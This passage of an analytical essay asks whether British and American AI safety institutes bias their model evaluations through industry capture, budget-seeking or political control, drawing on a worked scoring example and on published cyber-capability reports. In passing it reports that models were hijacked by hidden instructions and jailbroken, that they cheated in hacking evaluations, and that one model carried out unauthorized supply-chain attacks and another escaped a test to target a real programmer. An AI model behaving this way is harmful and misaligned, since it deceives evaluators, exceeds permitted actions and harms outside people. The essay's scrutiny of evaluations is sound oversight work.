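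Timing can mislead in a similar way. Developers release models every few months, so some alarming reports will appear just before a budget decision by coincidence. An institute would look more suspicious if it had alarming and reassuring results ready at the same time, but published the alarming ones before the decision and the reassuring ones after it.

A change of government distinguishes political control from budget-seeking only if the new government wants to hear less about danger. Staff who obey it will write calmer reports, while staff who want a bigger budget will look for a different danger that worries the government. Open-weight models allow a cleaner test because their weights don't change. If the institute retests the same model under the new government and reports a different risk, the model can't be the reason, although better testing methods could be.

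Independent tests are the most useful of the five observations, because they can separate bias from accuracy as well as one theory from another. But tests by different institutes aren't always independent. CAISI and AISI assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, so their agreement on it doesn't show that either was right. Two institutes that test separately could also make the same mistake if they use the same software.

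It is hard to judge an institute's risk estimates by later events. If an institute gives each of 20 dangers a 15% chance and its estimates are accurate, about three should occur, so one attack or one quiet year proves very little. And when a developer responds to a warning by fixing the weakness, it prevents the harm that would have shown the warning was right.

### An invented example

Suppose an institute scores two models for risk on a ten-point scale. One comes from a partner and the other from a rival, and the evidence supports a score of 5 for each. Budget-seeking would add, say, 2 points to both scores. Capture would subtract 2 from the partner's score and add 2 to the rival's.

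| | Partner's model | Rival's model |
|---|---|---|
| Score the evidence supports | 5 | 5 |
| Budget-seeking alone | 7 | 7 |
| Capture alone | 3 | 7 |
| Both together | 5 | 9 |

When both biases are at work, they cancel out and the partner's score is correct. An outsider who retested only the partner's model would conclude that the institute was unbiased. If a reform then ended budget-seeking but left capture in place, the partner's score would fall to 3 and become less accurate.

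An outsider who retested both models would find errors of 0 and 4. That looks like enough to work out the size of each bias, but it isn't. Let *u* be the number of points that budget-seeking adds to both scores, *s* the number that capture takes off the partner's score, and *h* the number that it adds to the rival's. The errors give two equations:

*u* − *s* = 0

*u* + *h* = 4

The two equations have three unknowns, so many answers fit. In the example, *u*, *s* and *h* are all 2, but the same errors would appear if *u* and *s* were 0 and *h* were 4, meaning there is no budget-seeking and capture only harms the rival. They would also appear if *u* and *s* were 4 and *h* were 0, meaning the institute exaggerates everything to raise money but spares its partner. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that *s* + *h* is 4, so the outsider can measure how much the institute favors the partner,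 but not how much it exaggerates for money. Assuming that capture changes both scores equally would give a single answer, but nothing in the scores supports that assumption.

To find *u*, the outsider needs a time when the budget motive is weaker. Suppose the sponsor fixes the institute's budget for five years, and new reports on equally risky models then give scores of 3 and 7. Both scores are 2 lower than before, which suggests that *u* was 2. This works only if nothing else, such as the minister or the testing method, changed at the same time.

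### When the true risks differ

The two models in the example had the same true risk, but real models rarely do. A reader who sees scores of 5 and 9 and has no independent test can't tell whether the institute is biased or the rival's model is more dangerous. If the evidence supports scores of 5 and 7, half of the four-point gap is real. A real difference is a serious possibility when the rival's model has open weights. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) says that the strength of safeguards can vary hugely between developers and depending on whether a model's weights are open.

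One remedy is to follow a developer whose relationship with the institute changes. In May 2026, CAISI announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Capture theory predicts that CAISI's reports on their models would then become milder relative to independent tests, while its reports on developers whose status stayed the same would not. Because this compares each company with its own past, lasting differences between companies don't affect the result. It still wouldn't measure budget-seeking, which raises scores both before and after an agreement. About a month later, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, so outsiders can't make the comparison.

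### Few cases

Even an unbiased institute makes errors, and with only a few reports they can look like a pattern. Suppose that honest error in a single score has a standard deviation of 2 points, and that a researcher has *n* reports on partners' models and *n* on rivals', along with a reliable estimate of the true risks. The standard error of the difference between the two groups' average errors is then

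2 × √(2/*n*)

With one report of each kind, the standard error of the difference is 2.8 points. The four-point difference in the example is only 1.4 times as large, so it could easily be luck. With four reports of each kind, the standard error falls to 1.4 points. The same difference is then 2.8 times as large as the standard error, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

But the bias in the example is large, and an institute that wants to keep its credibility would probably allow a much smaller one. If capture moved each score by half a point, the researcher would need 32 reports of each kind for the difference to be twice its standard error. Even then, about half of studies that size would fail to detect the bias. AISI had tested just over 30 models in total by December 2025, two years after its creation.

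Changes of government are rarer still. Since AISI began, Britain has had one, in July 2024, and the United States has had one, in January 2025. Each country therefore provides only one before-and-after comparison, and AI models improved quickly throughout.

### Selected cases

Outsiders see only the tests that someone has chosen to make public. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of developers' models, including some still unreleased models, but few of the results are public. Meanwhile, President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, as CAISI explained when it published its evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. CAISI later published an evaluation of another Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

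A rule like this could remove the cases that would distinguish the theories. In the invented example, the rival's model scores 7 under either capture alone or budget-seeking alone. If the institute publishes only that score, an outsider who retests the model can show that the score is exaggerated but not why. The partner's score would show why, since it is 3 under one theory and 7 under the other, but the institute keeps it private.

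Choosing which reports to publish can mislead readers even when every published report is accurate. Suppose an institute tests 40 models for risk and scores them correctly, giving four rivals' models an 8 each and the other 36 an average of 5. The average for all 40 is 5.3. If the institute publishes only the four, a reader who takes them as typical will think the average risk is 8. Checking each report against its test results won't reveal the problem.

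In December 2025, AISI published a selection of combined results from its tests, including a chart that compares the safeguards of two leading models without naming them. Such results can show whether models in general are becoming safer, but not whether the institute treats partners more gently than rivals. Withholding the names may be a reasonable condition of access, or a favor to the developers.

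An institute could reduce the problem without revealing dangerous details by listing every test when it begins and later recording whether it published the result. Outsiders would then know how many partner and rival tests were unpublished, though they would still have to guess the scores.

### Proving capture

Carpenter and Moss set three requirements for a claim of capture:

- The claim must include an account of the public interest that other people could challenge and show to be wrong.
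- It must show that policy shifted away from that interest and toward the industry's.
- It must show that the industry intended the shift and acted to bring it about, effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

For the first requirement, Carpenter suggests on ProMarket that the purposes written into statutes can stand in for the public interest. Neither institute began with a statute of its own, so a researcher needs another standard. The simplest is that reports should match the evidence, except where publishing details would help an attacker. This standard is clear enough to dispute. Someone could argue, for example, that an institute should exaggerate slightly when companies are too complacent.

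The second and third requirements have to be met together. A developer may persuade testers to soften a draft by showing that the testers' software was faulty. Records would then show that the developer wanted a milder report, asked for it and got it, even though the change made the report more accurate. A study of rulemaking at the US Department of Transportation inferred capture from businesses' heavy involvement and consistent influence. Wallach makes a similar objection to it, that the same data would appear if businesses had simply won the argument.

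The third requirement also rules out some evidence that seems to show capture. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would increasingly take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as a sign of capture, but Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one observer with a stake in the matter expected. An OpenAI executive's remark that the company had a close relationship with CAISI is even weaker evidence, because the executive didn't predict any favor.

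This test is hard to pass. Carpenter and Moss accept that it may miss real cases, but they think false accusations of capture are currently much more common. Their best American candidate is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the market, and even in that case they call proof of the industry's role "elusive".

### A matching standard for budget-seeking

Carpenter and Moss note that other interests could take the industry's place in their definition. Putting the institute itself there gives a standard for budget-seeking. It is a construction for the purpose of this comparison, and neither they nor Niskanen proposed it:

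- The claim must include an account, open to challenge, of the risk that the institute's evidence supported when it wrote its reports.
- It must show that the reports repeatedly went above that level, in ways that strengthened the case for a larger budget.
- It must show that the institute's leaders intended this and acted on it, and that their actions plausibly caused an appreciable part of the exaggeration.

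Better evidence of budget-seeking bias would be a draft that a director made more frightening, against the testers' advice, before sending it to the treasury. This would support the claim even if the budget did not rise. A budget increase after a warning would not be enough to show bias, because a sensible sponsor also pays more when a real danger grows. A funding request that cites an alarming result would not be enough either, if the result is accurate.

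Intent should be easier to prove in budget-seeking than in capture, because the people who want the money also control the reports. An investigator might need only the institute's drafts and emails. To prove capture, the investigator would also need evidence from the developer, which has little reason to provide it. If researchers find more proof of budget-seeking than of capture, the difference may partly reflect which records they could get.

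Both standards exclude sincere bias. Carpenter and Moss also apply their test to cultural capture, so a shared outlook counts as capture only if companies deliberately created it for their own benefit. Similarly, a director who honestly overestimates a danger and asks for money to deal with it would not meet the standard for budget-seeking. The reports would still be biased, and comparing them with independent tests could show that without establishing anyone's motives.

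## What the institutes' published evaluations show

AISI published its results on Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, when few outsiders could have exposed an exaggeration. Several organizations later measured the same model, which gives the best chance so far to check an institute's report against other evidence.

### AISI's warning about Mythos

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* covers two kinds of test. In capture-the-flag exercises, a model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time at the expert level, where no model had completed a task before April 2025. The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Anthropic's Opus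 4.6.

Mythos failed to finish a second simulated network, which included industrial equipment. AISI warned that this was weak evidence about the model's ability to attack such equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary office computers and never reached the equipment. AISI also said that both networks were easier to attack than real ones because they had no defenders or security software and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it a way in, but AISI could not "say for sure" whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

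Journalists took different messages from this. Quinn, writing for the news site DIGIT, thought it was still unclear whether Mythos posed the threat Anthropic described. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* led with the successful takeover. But both reported AISI's main caveat, which suggests that *R*, the risk a sensible reader would infer, was close to *E*, the risk the evidence supported.

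The warning helped Anthropic as well as AISI. Anthropic had kept the model from the public and started Project Glasswing, a program worth over $100 million, to help software makers fix their flaws first. Confirmation from a government laboratory made these decisions look responsible and the model look impressive. AISI gained attention and a reason to build harder tests, which it announced in the same report. Both an institute that wanted to please Anthropic and one that wanted more money would therefore have stressed the danger. Neither motive explains very well why AISI was more cautious than Anthropic, which had called the model's hacking skills a leap. AISI called the model a step up and explained what the tests had not shown.

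If anything, AISI's first report understated the model's capabilities. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, finished the company network in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three of ten. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) identifies this checkpoint as the one Anthropic had given to Glasswing companies on April 7, so those companies were using a more capable model than the one in AISI's first report. AISI reported what it had found in the version it tested and published the more alarming results a month later, so the understatement was not reassurance bias. A developer could supply a weaker version on purpose, but testing that begins before release has to use whatever version exists at the time.

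Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks and put Mythos about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. This check is only partly independent, because several of the benchmarks are AISI's own and AISI paid Epoch AI for a different study in 2024. But CAISI's figures are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives Mythos 57%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's Opus 4.8 38% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether models can write code that exploits a known software flaw. On CAISI's capture-the-flag test, though, GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos.

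Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding flaws. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Twenty-one large organizations recorded 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 average, but Glasswing had also paid for much more searching. AISI's exercises don't settle this, because a small simulated network with planted flaws differs greatly from software that experts have checked for years.

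The budget-seeking theory predicts that an institute will exaggerate danger, so other testers should find less danger than it reported. On writing attack code, other testers did not find less danger. The Mythos reports are more consistent with accurate reporting than with either capture or budget-seeking.

### Reports that abilities are growing fast

A report on the pace of progress may affect an institute's budget more than a report on one model. A minister who believes that AI models' hacking abilities double every few months will expect to need more testing each year.

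In its first Frontier AI Trends Report, published in December 2025, AISI wrote that models had progressed from hacking tasks for people with less than a year's experience to tasks that typically need ten years or more. They could also complete hour-long software tasks over 40% of the time, compared with less than 5% in late 2023. The charts follow the best model so far at each date, so the line can never fall, even if a newer model does worse. This is a sensible way to track the greatest danger, but it makes progress look smoother than it is. AISI later found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the set of tests.

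The May report measures the length of a hacking task by how long a human expert would need to complete it. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even that trend. AISI acknowledged several weaknesses in these figures. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and it had timed real experts on little more than a third of the set. The newest models solved almost all of the longest tasks, so the tests could not establish the models' limits.

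The result was still fairly robust. The estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months with any single model before Mythos left out. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models on its own software tasks.

AISI had also made models look weaker by limiting each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It set this limit so that it could compare new models with old ones. Around the start of July, it published results with much higher limits.

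### The case for expensive tests

AISI's *More compute, more capability* argues that tests with low token limits can seriously understate what models can do. With 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert about two hours. With 50 million, this rose to 14 hours. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, so each doubling in task length took about five-eighths as long. No model finished the simulated company network with fewer than 30 million tokens.

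This scientific claim also supports a larger budget. The study behind it used 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with five attempts at each. Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per attempt raises the maximum one model can use from about 0.9 billion tokens to nearly 18 billion. A finance ministry would want to know what it gets for spending up to twenty times as much.

Larger token budgets help models a lot at hacking. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks. All ten models that tried the capture-the-flag tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens, although the researchers counted a gain of just one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens as improvement. The models were also told whether each answer was correct, which would be unrealistic in many jobs but is less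 so in hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attack worked. An earlier AISI study with the security firm Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, also found that testers need large token budgets.

The evidence on software engineering is weaker than AISI's summary suggests. AISI wrote that increasing the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software benchmarks by about 25%. But testers often allow far more than 1 million. McFadyen and colleagues put the top of the usual range at about 7.3 million tokens for one benchmark and 16 million for the other, and found that raising the limit further added only 1.3 and 0.3 percentage points, respectively. Both sets of figures can be correct because they start from different limits. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what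 AI agents* repeated the 25% figure and singled out software development as an area of notable gains.

For software, then, *R* was probably somewhat above *E*. The lower starting point had some basis, since some testers do stop early. CAISI, for example, allowed 500,000 tokens, counted by its own method, on a similar software benchmark. But AISI could have published both comparisons, just as it gave two ranges for the gap between open and closed models. It mentioned only in a footnote that extra computing made no difference on a medical benchmark.

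METR (2026) argues that a plain score is good enough where extra spending barely changes it, but that testers have to account for spending where the score keeps rising. This supports AISI's argument about hacking but not a general case for bigger tests.

AISI's next steps also count against budget-seeking, because an institute that mainly wanted to spend more would have little use for them. It began work on predicting the results of expensive runs from cheap ones, and by late September 2026 it had released a free tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

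### CAISI on DeepSeek

CAISI's most disputed report covers DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that doesn't give CAISI early access to its models. The September 2025 report compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. CAISI also tested hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in an email or document to divert an AI agent from its user's task. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

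The press release said that DeepSeek's models lagged in "performance, cost, security and adoption". There is little evidence for the claim about cost. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance, and the release generalized this to comparable American models.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, went much further than the testers. He said in the release that the report was clear that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes the testers' warnings that the results were preliminary, that the methods had known limitations and that including a model did not "assert their superiority over any other model". This looks like the pattern to expect from political control, in which a cautious report becomes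 bolder as it passes through a minister's office. Nobody outside has seen the drafts, but the testers' warnings and Lutnick's claims are both public.

Press coverage was even less precise. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, wrote that DeepSeek was slower than some American rivals, although CAISI's release included no findings about speed.

Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls the report a political "hit piece". Hartford builds uncensored open models and so has a stake in the matter, but makes several specific objections:

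- CAISI presented no evidence of spyware or hidden backdoors, yet its warnings about national security led people to fear them.
- It blurred the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running the downloaded model on one's own computer, which doesn't.
- It left out other open models, such as Meta's Llama, and older American ones, which might have been just as easy to jailbreak.
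- It tested for Chinese political bias but not for American bias.
- Some of its benchmarks were private, so nobody else could repeat the tests.

The complaint about missing comparisons is fair, but the test did include one American open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss. CAISI also didn't claim in its release to have found a backdoor. The objection about political bias is harder to answer. NIST's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)* lists the search for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems among the center's tasks but has no equivalent for American systems, so even honest testers who follow that list will find only one country's propaganda.

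### Later reports on Chinese models

CAISI's later reports were drier, and each contained something that a Chinese developer could quote with pleasure.

| Model and date of report | Comparison with American models | Most favorable finding |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | Below GPT-5 and Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks | Best score of seven models on one math test |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind overall | Cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks |
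| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | About six months behind overall and four months in hacking | No publicly known hijacking attack succeeded |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 (with AISI) | Reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models | Finished the attack once in ten attempts |

Some of the wording was still slanted against the Chinese models. CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as "only a modest improvement" on an earlier DeepSeek model. The score rose from 37% to 51% on one of CAISI's two hacking benchmarks and didn't change on the other. On one of the math tests, the share of wrong answers halved, from 14% to 7%. "Modest" is a defensible description of the average gain, but the results didn't require the drafter to add "only".

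CAISI also began to answer the critics in its reports. In its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) explained that it had fixed its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which the model did badly. It used the settings that DeepSeek recommended and reproduced one of the company's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. CAISI, whose tests included some that DeepSeek had not reported, found the model eight months behind the leading American ones, compared with about two months by DeepSeek's results.

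The private test results remain hard to interpret. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 5 points below Opus 4.6 on a public software benchmark but 16 points below it on CAISI's private one. DeepSeek's model may have seen the public questions during training, which would inflate its public score, or the private test may happen to suit American models. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the questions. They can run ExploitBench, though, on which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, got about half the score of GPT-5.5.

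AISI's tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro provide another check on CAISI's findings, at least on hacking. From these tests, AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of a model released four months earlier. If CAISI were exaggerating the American lead to please the politicians it answers to, the British estimate should be clearly smaller, but it isn't. The check is weaker because the two institutes share software.

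The capture prediction concerns risk, and these reports also expose a gap in it. A model that is bad at hacking is less dangerous in a criminal's hands, so a report that stresses how far a Chinese model trails makes it look safer in one respect. A company selling American models would want customers to hear that Chinese models are both less capable and less secure. The 2025 press release contained both messages, which fits capture if the prediction is about how attractive the rival's product looks. But the commerce secretary had his own reasons to promote American industry, and no public evidence shows that a developer requested or influenced the report.

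Testers can present the same achievement quite differently. In April, AISI made Mythos's first completion of the company network a main result. In July, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had also completed it, and that its safeguards had not stopped it from trying. The opening summary mentions the safeguards and the average of 17 steps, but the completed attack appears only in the detailed results. Four closed models had already completed the network, so a fifth was less newsworthy. But Kimi K3's developer was about to let anyone download the model, which arguably made this completion more important to defenders than the first.

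In this case the institutes made a rival's model seem less alarming than they could have. Both capture and budget-seeking predict the opposite for rivals. The institutes may have wanted to show that American models are ahead, or the team may simply have put the comparison with the best models first.

The comparison is also a flawed guide to misuse. The testers switched off the American models' external filters to measure their full abilities, but a criminal using the public versions would face those filters. The released versions of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 helped with attack code. The gap of some months in ability therefore overstates how much less useful an open model is to an attacker.

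### CAISI on American models

CAISI once published reports devoted to American models. In November and December 2024, under the Biden administration and before its name changed, it released joint evaluations with AISI of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Its reports on the Chinese models DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM-5.2 all came out under the Trump administration.

Political control explains this change of subject well, since the president told CAISI in his AI Action Plan to publish on Chinese models. It also helps explain what happened after June 2026, when officials reportedly ordered CAISI to stop publishing. CAISI still released findings on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 on July 17 (CAISI, 2026) and Kimi K3 six days later.

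The report came out only a week after Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, so the release set the timing. Budget-seeking could otherwise explain the dates, because lawmakers were discussing CAISI's funding that summer.

These reports do include American models for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment names Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and gives their scores, while the Kimi K3 report mostly refers to the best American models as a group. Models used this way usually compare well, because the testers chose them as the ones to beat. A report devoted to an American model would have to discuss its faults at length.

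CAISI has published at least one finding that reflects badly on every leading developer. It worked with AISI, several AI companies and the security company Gray Swan to analyze a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. CAISI's developer partners helped with the analysis, so they evidently accepted a result that was bad for the whole field. A report that ranked one of them last would have been harder for them to accept.

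### AISI on its partners' weaknesses

Capture should be easiest to see in AISI's reports on safeguards, because a broken filter embarrasses a developer more than a powerful model does. In September 2025, AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI under a title about improving model security. The title emphasizes repair, which suits the companies but also describes the work accurately.

Other publications were less comfortable for the companies. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for bypassing the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems, and the companies that had invested most in safeguards had the most to lose. In July it reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. This is awkward for the institute too, because undetected cheating would inflate its scores.

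The clearest evidence against capture is AISI's report on September 28, 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. In such an attack, someone plants malicious code in software that others rely on. AISI named the model in the headline, even though OpenAI had given the institute access to Astra and pledged money to its research fund. An institute that rewarded such favors would have treated the company gently.

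The comparison with OpenAI's older models spared the company a public ranking against its competitors. But a captured institute could easily have described the result as a general problem with new models, without naming any company.

AISI also disclosed its own failure, a test in which Mythos 5 had targeted a real programmer, and in October it published an analysis of why the model had done so. Although a dangerous model helps the case for more testing, the testers' failure to keep it from reaching the outside world does not. Staff who cared only about avoiding blame would have tried to keep the incident quiet, although the people affected might have exposed it anyway.

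### What happened next

In its April report, AISI told organizations to install security updates promptly and control access to their systems, and referred them to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises on computer security. The NCSC had earlier forecast that AI tools would almost certainly make attackers better at exploiting known flaws by 2027, leading to more attacks on systems without the latest updates.

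The NCSC reported in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September, according to CyberScoop. Their methods were familiar but faster and cheaper, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Some attackers used inexpensive open models, and others bought illicit access to closed ones.

This broadly matches what AISI had written. Its tests had shown a danger to weakly defended networks but had not settled whether strongly defended ones were also at risk. Because the attackers used open models, AISI's finding that those models were only months behind looks more useful than the calm summary of Kimi K3.

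The match is weaker evidence than it first appears. AISI never predicted the number of attacks, so the November account can't show whether AISI's warnings were too strong or too weak. The NCSC is also a government body that works with AISI and has its own budget to defend. Criminals might also have increased their attacks that autumn for reasons unrelated to better models.

### Too few reports to measure a small bias

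In 2026, AISI published reports on the hacking abilities of two partner models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and of three from Chinese developers: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If honest error has the same standard deviation of 2 points on a ten-point scale as in the earlier example, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is

2 × √(1/2 + 1/3) ≈ 1.8

A four-point difference in treatment would be 2.2 times as large and barely detectable. A one-point difference would be too small to distinguish from noise. These estimates are optimistic because they assume that someone has converted each report into a risk score and knows the correct score, and that errors in different reports are unrelated. The last assumption is doubtful because the same team used many of the same tests for all five models.

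CAISI's record is even harder to interpret. It has published five reports on Chinese developers' models since September 2025, counting the joint one. Its two reports devoted to partners' models date from 2024, before the change of president. Any difference between the two sets of reports could reflect the new administration as easily as the developers' influence.
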